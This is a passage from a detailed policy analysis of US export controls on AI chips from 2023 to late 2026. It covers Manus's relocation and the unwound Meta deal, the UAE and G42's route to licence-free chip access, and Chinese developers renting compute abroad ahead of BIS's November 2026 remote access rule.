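The order of events suggests that Manus moved partly to protect its access to American money. But it also depended on American AI models that their developers did not offer in China, and most of its potential customers were abroad. Any of these reasons could have been enough. The company's published statements do not establish why it moved, and it would have had good reason not to tell the Chinese government that it was leaving to satisfy the US government.

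The move seemed to have worked when Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. But on 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds. Some of the sellers, including Benchmark, had already received their money, and Meta had built Manus's technology into its own systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Chinese authorities also reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country.

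Separating Meta and Manus took four months. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). By July, the Chinese technology company Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*). Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September.

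In October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part. HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese business, invested after Manus's American owner, Meta, had to leave. Earlier press reports put the company's value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Manus is still based in Singapore but is hiring a team to build products for China, a market it had left a year before.

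The move was a real change and evidently satisfied American buyers, but Beijing still treated the sale as a Chinese security matter. Investors told the Wall Street Journal that such interventions could scare foreign backers away from Chinese technology companies. If they are right, a founder who wants American money now has a reason to leave China earlier, before there is much technology or staff for Beijing to claim.

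The US proposal would also make moving less useful. A company's principal place of business could be the place from which its managers direct it, so an AI developer registered in Singapore but run mainly from China could fall under the ban. So could a company more than half owned by Chinese investors. Manus's new shareholders and its plans for China may therefore make it harder for American venture firms to invest in it again, depending on how much the Chinese investors own and where its managers work.

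### State funds, banks and the stock market

Chinese money has replaced some of the lost American capital, though much of it goes to chipmakers rather than AI developers. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The third, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two together. China's six largest state-owned banks contributed about a third of it.

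Fear of American chip controls cannot have been the main reason for the programme, which began too early. It is a more plausible reason for the size of the third fund, which came after two rounds of controls. But advanced factories have also become more expensive, and Beijing wanted a larger chip industry anyway. No study appears to have estimated how much smaller the third fund would have been without the threat of further controls.

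AI developers have raised money on the stock market. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese start-ups that train their own models, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. BIS had put Zhipu on the Entity List a year earlier. The chip designer Moore Threads listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and another chip designer, Biren, listed in Hong Kong the following month. Both had been on the Entity List since October 2023.

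These companies' prospectuses disclose the US restrictions as a risk to their business. This shows that the companies knew about the restrictions, but it is weak evidence that they sold shares because of them. Companies have to warn investors about serious risks whatever they want the money for, and developing AI models is expensive even without restrictions. For companies already on the Entity List, the warnings also describe a control in force. A stated plan to use the proceeds to buy a particular stock of chips before a new rule took effect would be much stronger evidence.

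Listing also helps a company under the investment rules, because both the current programme and the 2026 proposal exempt publicly traded shares unless the investor also gets special rights over how the company is run. An American fund that could not buy a private stake in an AI start-up might therefore be able to buy its shares once they trade. The Entity List does not change this, because it restricts exports to a company rather than investment in it. According to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), the new bans are likely to fall most heavily on private companies and those about to go public.

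### Who pays if the chips cannot be delivered or used

A buyer and seller who expect a control can decide in advance who will bear the loss. If the buyer pays a deposit that it forfeits when a control stops delivery, the seller can accept a greater risk of a ban. Take the earlier H20 example, with a price p of $12,000, a production cost c of $5,000 and reusable parts worth s = $1,000. With a forfeited deposit k, making the chip pays on average when the chance of delivery, q, satisfies:

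q > (c − s − k) / (p − s − k)

A deposit of $2,000 lowers the required chance from 36 to 22 per cent, and one of $4,000 removes the seller's risk entirely. If the deposit is refundable, the buyer has lent the seller money but taken on none of the risk.

Sellers and buyers have both borne losses. Nvidia took a large charge on the H20 despite any deposits from customers, and Huawei had to set money aside in 2020 for purchase contracts it could not cancel.

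A developer that leases chips needs less money upfront than one that buys them, and can leave more of the risk with the owner. Suppose a data centre operator buys $100 million of chips and leases them to a Chinese company for three years at $50 million a year. After one year, a new rule bars the company from using them. If the contract requires payment regardless, the company still owes $100 million. If the contract ends when its use becomes unlawful, the operator has received only $50 million and must find another customer. A cancellation fee would split the loss. Operators can offer generous cancellation terms when chips are scarce, because another customer will probably take the capacity.

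Lenders have also accepted Nvidia chips as collateral since at least 2023, and an export control can change the value of that collateral. Suppose a bank lends $70 million, to be repaid evenly over four years, to an operator that rents its chips to a Chinese tenant. A year later, when the operator still owes $52.5 million, a new control makes the tenant leave. If the chips would sell for $60 million, the bank can recover its money. If several operators lose Chinese tenants at once and the price falls to $45 million, the bank loses $7.5 million. A bank that expects a control can protect itself by lending less or requiring faster repayment, which leaves the operator with less money for chips.

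The same control may make chips already in China more valuable, since buyers there can no longer get new ones. Higher prices, like those reported for H200 servers on the mainland, help a lender only if it can seize and sell the chips, and selling them to another Chinese company may require a US licence.

Most of these contracts are private, and no systematic study of their terms appears to exist. If deposits, cancellation fees or interest rates changed after the first reports of a new control, that would be stronger evidence that the parties expected it than a clause mentioning export licences. Lawyers may copy such a clause from one contract to the next without expecting any particular rule.

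## How third countries secured chip access before licensing rules, 2023 to 2026

Countries that are not the main target of US export controls may still need US permission to import advanced chips. Once a licence is required, they cannot stockpile chips without one, so they try to make approval more likely. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did this for several years. Its leading AI company, G42, dropped its Chinese suppliers and took on Microsoft as a shareholder, while the government promised to invest heavily in the United States. By July 2026, G42 could buy advanced American chips without a licence, but only until April 2027. The UAE had also supported the United States in a war by then, so it is hard to tell how much its earlier preparations contributed.

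### G42's break with Huawei

G42 is an AI holding company whose chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. Until late 2023 it bought servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei while working with American companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia.

The US government began restricting chip sales to the Middle East before G42 chose between the US and China. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell some A100s and H100s to certain customers, including some in the Middle East, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*. Nvidia did not name the countries. Verdict linked thousands of orders for Nvidia's chips to talks between China and the UAE on AI cooperation. It attributed the orders to AI projects rather than to expected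 export controls, so its report is not evidence of early buying.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that G42 also owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance. G42's investment arm, 42XFund, later said it had sold all its investments in China, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank.

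Xiao was unusually open about the motive, saying G42 could not do much more with its Chinese partners if it wanted closer relations with American ones. He said the US government had given G42 the impression that it needed to be very cautious. He also said Chinese companies were not leaders in AI, which would be a commercial reason to leave them. But G42 acted weeks after the New York Times reported US officials' concerns about its links with China, so political pressure probably determined the timing.

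Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2025) says the two companies also signed an agreement to meet or exceed US standards on security, export controls and customer checks, and that it consulted the US and UAE governments and members of both parties in Congress. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, welcomed the partnership as an alternative to Huawei. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 was giving up its Chinese stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology.

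The table sets the UAE's main steps against the controls that applied at the time.

| Date | Step | US controls |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | G42 says it will phase out Huawei hardware | Some chip sales to the Gulf already need a licence |
| April 2024 | Microsoft invests in G42 | Licences still needed; Diffusion Rule nine months away |
| May 2025 | UAE agrees to match chip imports with US investment | BIS abandons the Diffusion Rule, but the UAE still needs licences |
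| November 2025 | G42 gets approval for up to 35,000 chips | Approval depends on security and reporting conditions |
| July 2026 | UAE government and G42 no longer need chip licences | G42's exemption expires in April 2027 |

G42 therefore broke with Huawei too late to act before the first control, and was instead trying to influence how US officials applied the licence requirement and what they did next. Its partnership with Microsoft did help to bring chips into the UAE. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there. However, these were for Microsoft's own data centres, and Microsoft attributes the licences largely to its security work, so it might have obtained some of the licences without investing in G42.

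### The Diffusion Rule and its four-month window

The Biden administration slowed licences for the Gulf while it worked on a global framework, which became the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips under an exception to the licence requirement. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, faced a presumption of denial. For most others, including the UAE, BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached a national limit and then refuse them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

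The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 countries as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China. The UAE was not among them, although the Emirati company G42 had announced its break with Huawei 13 months earlier.

Buyers outside the top group had two ways around the national limits. Small orders did not need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* puts the allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Data centre operators could apply for approved status by accepting security conditions. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, while one from a country such as the UAE could get approval only for specified locations. Microsoft's partnership with G42 would therefore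 have been useful under the Diffusion Rule, although there is no sign the companies designed it for that purpose.

Buyers in Malaysia and other countries where chips did not yet need a licence had four months to import as many as they could get before compliance with the new licensing rules was due on 15 May 2025. Buyers in the UAE did not have this opportunity because they already needed licences.

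In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published ten days after President Trump took office, the law firm Gibson Dunn urged clients to develop the procedures they would need to win licences or qualify for exceptions. The firm expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating the new administration. Its advice was about compliance, so it does not show that anyone bought chips earlier than planned.

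Buyers also had reasons not to hurry. Four months was too short for a company at the back of a long queue to get its chips, and a company that expected Trump to drop the rule could save money by waiting. If monthly server imports in countries facing national limits rose relative to those in the 18 allied countries before 15 May, then fell back after BIS abandoned the rule, that would suggest buyers hurried anyway.

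When BIS announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, it told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that this announcement was not a final rescission. But GAO treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as a rule itself, which made it subject to the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

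For the next 18 months, buyers in many countries relied on BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. In July 2026, BIS wrote in the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it was still enforcing the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies covered by the headquarters test. According to WilmerHale, BIS announced the rule's formal rescission on 15 November 2026, together with new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where buyers had avoided the Diffusion Rule.

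### Chips in return for investment

The UAE reached its own agreement with the Trump administration in May 2025. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth of these, up to 100,000, would go to G42, about as many as American officials had earlier considered for the whole country. The agreement runs at least through 2027 and possibly to 2030, according to TechInformed.

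In return, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and to match chip imports with American investment dollar for dollar. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* describes the second condition as a dollar of US infrastructure for every dollar the UAE spent on its own developments. That version would require more investment, because a data centre also needs buildings, power and cooling. If chips made up half of a data centre's cost, matching all domestic spending would require twice as much investment as matching the chips.

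This condition raised the effective price of the hardware by less than the doubling Tom's Hardware describes, because the UAE would own the American assets and earn income from them. If the UAE buys $1 billion of chips and puts another $1 billion into US data centres that earn 2 percentage points a year less than its next-best investment, the condition costs it $20 million a year. Over ten years that comes to $200 million, which adds a fifth to the price of the chips. The condition would cost nothing if the UAE would have made the same investment anyway.

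The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is much larger than the cost of the chips it would buy. At an assumed $50,000 each, 500,000 chips a year would cost $25 billion, or $250 billion over ten years. The UAE has not broken the pledge down into projects, and BIS valued the country's existing investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, so some of the pledged money may not be new. The pledge was probably part of a wider bargain that also covered trade and defence.

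American companies got their chips first. In September 2025 Microsoft obtained licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, almost three times what it had already built up in the UAE. Oracle and others followed, after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment. On 19 November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42's approval came six months after the agreement and covered about a third of its expected share for one year.

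### The thresholds of March 2026

In early March 2026 the Trump administration confirmed that it was considering similar conditions for other countries. Tom's Hardware describes three levels, based on the number of GB300s or equivalent chips:

| Size of order | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Simplified export process |
| More than 1,000 but below 200,000 | Advance approval, an export licence and information about operations |
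| 200,000 or more | Direct investment in US AI data centres, possible inspections and security assurances |

Even long-standing allies would have faced the investment condition, although the Diffusion Rule had exempted 18 of them from its national limits. Tom's Hardware argues that the condition would encourage customers to look for alternatives to Nvidia.

The proposal would have given buyers a strong reason to keep orders just below 200,000 chips. Suppose a buyer who ordered more than that had to match the order's whole value, and matching cost a fifth of the amount invested, as in the earlier example. At $50,000 a chip, an order for 210,000 would cost $10.5 billion, and matching it would cost another $2.1 billion. That is $210,000 for each of the last 10,000 chips, on top of the price. A buyer could avoid this by ordering slightly less, by taking delivery before the rule began or, unless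 BIS added related orders together, by splitting the order between affiliates.

These are incentives rather than observed responses. The best evidence of what a buyer would accept comes from the UAE, which agreed to matching investment ten months before the proposal. Its deal was reportedly the model for the new conditions.

On 26 February BIS sent a replacement for parts of the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review. It withdrew the replacement on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The withdrawal notice did not mention the thresholds, so the replacement may not have contained them. But a buyer who resized an order in early March would soon have had reason to doubt that the change was necessary.

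### Licence-free chips until April 2027

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes close American allies. But for advanced chips, it removed the licence requirement only for the UAE government, G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries. The government's exemption does not cover state-owned companies. BIS also kept its controls on particular end uses and users, so G42 cannot lawfully pass chips to a restricted Chinese company.

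The change had several possible causes. BIS cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its investments and its own export controls. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. After the war began, Emirati officials lobbied the White House again and got a better reception. Sheikh Tahnoon and others had invested $500 million in a Trump family cryptocurrency company days before Trump's second inauguration. Democrats called this a conflict of interest, which the White House denied.

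Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same chip approval as G42 in November 2025. However, no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Some difference between the UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore probably mattered, and the most obvious candidate is the UAE's part in the war. Military cooperation alone does not fully explain the status, since Israel, a much older military partner of the United States, does not have it. G42's break with Huawei may have been necessary, but the exemption came more than two and a half years later.

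G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how the companies could meet it. Incorporating in a US state might be enough, or the administration might expect Americans to own a majority stake. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to a US company.

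The April deadline gives G42 a reason to buy chips early. Its planned share of 100,000 a year would amount to about 75,000 in the nine months of licence-free access, and it could seek more before April in case it loses the exemption. But it needs somewhere to install them. It can also apply to renew the exemption without becoming an American company, which lowers the risk of losing it, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving an application.

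### Aligning, diversifying or building at home

Aligning with the United States gave G42 access to better chips than Huawei could offer, but made it dependent on US government decisions. The company first gave up Chinese suppliers and investments, and may now have to give up Emirati control. Losing Emirati control would damage one of its main products, "sovereign AI", which it sells on the promise that customers' data and computing will stay under their own jurisdiction. If G42 became American, US law enforcement could use a warrant to demand data it held anywhere. The UAE has some protection against unwelcome terms because it is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and G42's American shareholders also want the company to keep its chips.

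Until December 2023, G42 tried to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. This made the Americans distrust it, which threatened its access to the better technology. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that G42 now expects chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. Buying from all three makes G42 less vulnerable to a shortage or price increase at any one of them, but it does not protect G42 from US export controls, because all three companies are American.

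Huawei was a poor second source for the UAE even in 2025. By July it was offering customers there only a few thousand Ascend 910Bs, plus remote access to better systems in China, and it had attracted little interest. BIS had warned in May that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls. A buyer that kept Huawei as a backup might therefore lose its main supplier, and Huawei was offering too few chips to replace it.

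The UAE is also building data centres at home, including a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft expects to spend more than $10 billion on its own data centres in the country between 2023 and 2029. Domestic data centres give the UAE jobs, power infrastructure and some influence over how operators use the chips. They still need imported accelerators, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of them. A future export control could stop the UAE from expanding these data centres or replacing worn-out chips.

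Making chips at home would reduce exposure to US export policy, but China still lacks enough high-bandwidth memory after spending tens of billions of dollars on its chip industry. Europe has an advantage in ASML's lithography machines. But ASML cancelled shipments to China at the US government's request in 2023, so being home to an essential supplier did not free the Netherlands from American pressure. A European data centre that runs on Nvidia chips would also depend on US export policy.

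## Renting compute abroad before the remote access rule, 2023 to November 2026

Chinese developers also used data centres in third countries, where they could rent Nvidia chips that US controls kept out of China. This gap in the controls lasted about three years. In late August 2026 the press reported that the US government might close it, and by 12 November Chinese companies were asking data centre operators about reserving capacity. A BIS rule that took effect a week later made such reservations hard to rely on, because whether it applies depends on who uses the chips, not when the customer signed. BIS also claimed that some earlier rentals had needed a licence even before the rule, which lawyers have questioned.

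### From overseas affiliates to rented chips

After the first accelerator controls of 2022, a Chinese company could still order the chips through an affiliate in another country. The headquarters test of November 2023 was meant to end this, and many Chinese developers then turned to renting compute from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP article in The Straits Times.

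In a rental, the operator buys and keeps the chips. The developer sends its data and programs over a network, trains a model on the operator's machines and copies the finished model back to China. The developer can pay by the hour for spare capacity, reserve a block of chips for a year or more, or have an operator build a data centre largely for its use. Training a large model usually requires a reservation or a dedicated site, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

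US rules seemed to allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. BIS had reasoned in its cloud computing advice that a company selling computing capacity does not ship goods, software or technology to the user. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether this included chips whose computing power a Chinese customer would rent (National Law Review, 2026). In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, whose limits on AI models would have restricted such services.

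Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Their imports are only a rough guide to how much compute Chinese customers rent there, since operators also serve local and Western customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, was one of the larger buyers. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

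Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. The best evidence for a single developer concerns Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to a Reuters article published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

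Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Traders have smuggled Nvidia chips into the country, so even if DePue is right, some of the four companies may have used smuggled chips instead of renting them abroad.

Developers did most of this renting in response to controls already in force. A developer that rented H100s in Malaysia in 2024 because it could not import them was not necessarily preparing for another rule.

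### Subsidiaries that bought before the guidance of 31 May 2026

Some Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries were able to buy chips outright despite the headquarters test, because suppliers could reasonably think BIS had stopped enforcing the test when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. On that reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could order accelerators without a licence, like any other Malaysian buyer.

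In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS rejected this reading, stating that the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule. A careful supplier could have known earlier that the test still applied. BIS had stated in its H200 policy of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) that it would presume denial for buyers with a Chinese parent, including buyers outside China, though this was a single passage in a rule about something else.

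A single industry source has estimated that subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands of chips before the guidance. BIS gave no figure that could confirm this, and the estimate should carry little weight without shipping records or company accounts. A surge in purchases in the spring of 2026 would suggest that the subsidiaries expected BIS to close the gap, while purchases spread evenly over the year would suggest that they were simply using it.

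BIS assured genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips, but it is unclear whether this helped a Chinese subsidiary that ran its own data centre. The assurance covered operators whose activities otherwise complied with the regulations, and buying the chips without a licence might have been a breach.

### The weeks before the rule

The press first reported a draft rule on remote access in late August. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, published on 28 August and based on a report by The Information, said the planned control would cover access through Thailand and Singapore and that officials might show it to trade groups as early as September. Chinese companies had some reason to doubt that it would take effect. In the previous 16 months Washington had abandoned the Diffusion Rule and withdrawn a planned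 replacement, and it was uncertain whether the Commerce Department had the legal authority to regulate remote access. Nvidia also lobbied against such a rule.

The politics began to change in late October, when reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Some US media called her a suspected Chinese spy, which AFP could not verify. US officials suspected Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, which the company denied. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Commerce Department came under pressure for not acting, including from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said it had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang.

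The same day, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared the scandal would lead to tighter rules. The headline of its article, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), describes a rush, but the details are more modest:

| Stage | What Reuters reported | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---:|
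| Internal discussion | A major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to lock in capacity | 3 |
| Enquiry | Some companies contacted data centre operators about reserving capacity | 3 |
| Plan | Smaller AI developers considered similar steps, including approaching large providers in South-East Asia | 2 |
| Signed contract | None | – |

These sources are good evidence of motive, because they connected the enquiries directly to an expected rule, but they give almost no evidence of how much compute companies rented. A company can ask ten operators for a quote without signing with any of them. Companies may have signed contracts that the sources did not know about or mention, but the public evidence shows only that they tried to prepare.

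It is also unclear when the companies started enquiring. They would have had 11 weeks to negotiate before Reuters published its article if the August report prompted the enquiries, but a few weeks at most if the scandal did, as the sources suggested. An operator may need more than a few weeks to find a large block of connected chips, especially when customers elsewhere want them too.

A developer that planned around the leaked draft would have prepared for a narrower rule than the final one. According to The Tech Portal, The Information had reported that the rule would cover Blackwell and newer chips in data centres that non-American companies ran in certain countries, including Norway and South Africa. American-run data centres would be exempt if they blocked users in embargoed countries. The final rule applies worldwide, includes older chips such as the H100 and does not give American-run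 data centres that exemption from its new limit on remote access. A developer that had moved its reservation to H200s, or to an American company's data centre in Japan, could still have needed the operator to get a licence.

Knowing the Commerce Department's usual process would not have helped much in predicting the rule either. In its announcement of 15 November, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

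### What took effect on 19 November

The rule took effect four days after BIS announced it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that it knows provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to covered customers. Covered customers are the companies to which the headquarters test applies.

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s exceed the limit. At an assumed $50,000 each, the B300s would cost about $11 million, a small purchase for a company that trains large models. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice as much computing power per year without a licence.

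A developer could still do useful work below the limit. At a fifth of their maximum speed, 757 H100s could complete the training computation for DeepSeek's V3, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in roughly four months. But V3 dates from 2024, and developers now train much larger models. Zhipu's planned GLM-5.5, for example, has about 3 trillion parameters, more than four times V3's 671 billion.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that it is less clear whether the operator must also add together the compute used by unrelated customers. If a data centre rented 300 H100s to each of three unrelated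 Chinese companies, each would use about 4.75 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they would use about 14.25 million.

The limit also covers indirect use. If a Singapore company rents the chips and trains a model on them for a Chinese company, that counts as serving the Chinese company. Suppliers have to find out how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre's operator cannot or will not tell them, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

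The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. Abroad, American operators have to observe the 12 million TPP limit like everyone else. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, provided that suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

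The limit also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The operator may provide the computing power only for such a system, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes anything that generates new content, so an online shop in China could rent chips abroad to decide which products to show its customers, but not to write the product descriptions.

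BIS let shipments already on their way on 19 November finish under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Data centres already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that they must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a refusal is not certain, but 90 days is a short time for many operators to apply and get an answer.

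BIS did not define "significant" in the 90-day provision, though it probably meant more than 12 million TPP. According to WilmerHale, it also did not say which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. BIS warned only of "future export restrictions", which suggests that an operator who ignored the deadline might lose access to new American chips.

### What a reservation signed on 12 November is worth

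Suppose that on the day of the Reuters article a Chinese developer reserved 2,000 H100s for a year from a Malaysian company with no other Chinese customers. The chips amount to about 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. The date on the contract gives the developer no protection. Its position depends on where the chips were on 19 November and whether it had begun to use them:

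| Position on 19 November | What the operator or supplier needs |
|---|---|
| The developer is using the chips | A licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| The chips are in the data centre, but the developer has not started | A licence before the developer starts |
| The chips are on their way to Malaysia | No new licence to complete a qualifying delivery within 30 days, but probably one before the developer starts |
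| The chips have not left the supplier | A licence before shipping them |

In the second case, a change from a permitted use to a restricted one needs a licence even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner, because BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. The 90 days do not help because they are for data centres already serving covered customers, and a reservation alone provides no computing power.

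Even in the best case, the developer could not count on keeping the chips for the full year it had reserved. If it started on 16 November and the operator failed to get a licence, it would lose access on 17 February, after 93 days. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, the year's rent is about $35 million, and about $26 million of that would be for time the developer could not use. The contract would determine whether it had to pay the $26 million. The operator could avoid needing a licence by cutting the reservation to 757 H100s.

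A company that imported 2,000 H20s before April 2025 is much safer than a renter. It keeps them in its own building in China, where the US government can block new deliveries and perhaps repairs but has no practical way to take the chips away. A renter depends on the operator every day. The operator is usually in a country where US officials have more influence, and it needs more American chips to stay in business, so it has good reason to cut off a customer when BIS requires it.

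Owning chips gives a company less protection when they are abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone would have less advanced computing power "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. A Chinese company that owns chips in Malaysia may need a licence to acquire more or to put them to a new use.

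Renters also cannot stockpile computing time, since unused hours are lost. A developer can keep a finished model, so with 11 weeks' warning it might have gained more by bringing a training run forward than by reserving capacity for the following year. Reuters mentioned only attempts to reserve capacity.

### Did earlier rentals already need a licence?

Besides setting the new limit, BIS asserted that its 2023 rule already applied to some rental data centres. It now reads that rule as covering chips shipped on behalf of a Chinese company, for example when that company is the buyer or will remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It said companies in breach "should" report themselves.

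Read this way, the 2023 rule covers different data centres from the new one. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 4,000 of them to a Chinese company, that company uses 40 per cent of the site and would not meet BIS's example of a majority user under the 2023 rule, but 4,000 chips far exceed the new limit. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the 600 chips are below the new limit, but the company uses 60 per cent of the site, so BIS could argue that the supplier had needed a licence since 2023.

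BIS has a reasonable argument in the clearest cases. If an operator orders chips at a Chinese company's request, for a building that only this company will use, the chips are "for" that company in the ordinary sense, and it would be odd for the licence requirement to depend on whose name is on the invoice. BIS called the November rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls on sales to Chinese companies, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*, a Romanian report based on Al Jazeera.

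The arguments against BIS seem stronger for ordinary rentals, which its own advice on cloud computing had seemed to allow. BIS also campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought its existing powers might not be enough. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. Mike Lawler, one of the bill's sponsors, told Congress that the existing physical controls did not apply to remote access.

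BIS could also have explained its reading in May 2026, when it issued guidance on the same 2023 requirement. The guidance mentioned data centre operators but not rentals or a 50 per cent test. Suppliers would have learned from it that they could not sell chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but not that they might need a licence to sell them to a Malaysian company with a large Chinese tenant. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable".

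Suppliers have to take the claim seriously even if a court might reject it. A company that reports a past sale could be penalised for something it believed was lawful, but staying silent could worsen its position if BIS investigates. A company that depends on BIS for future licences also has a reason not to challenge the agency in court. The same doubt about legal authority applies to parts of the new rule, because Congress has not passed the bill that would have settled it.

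### Responses up to early December

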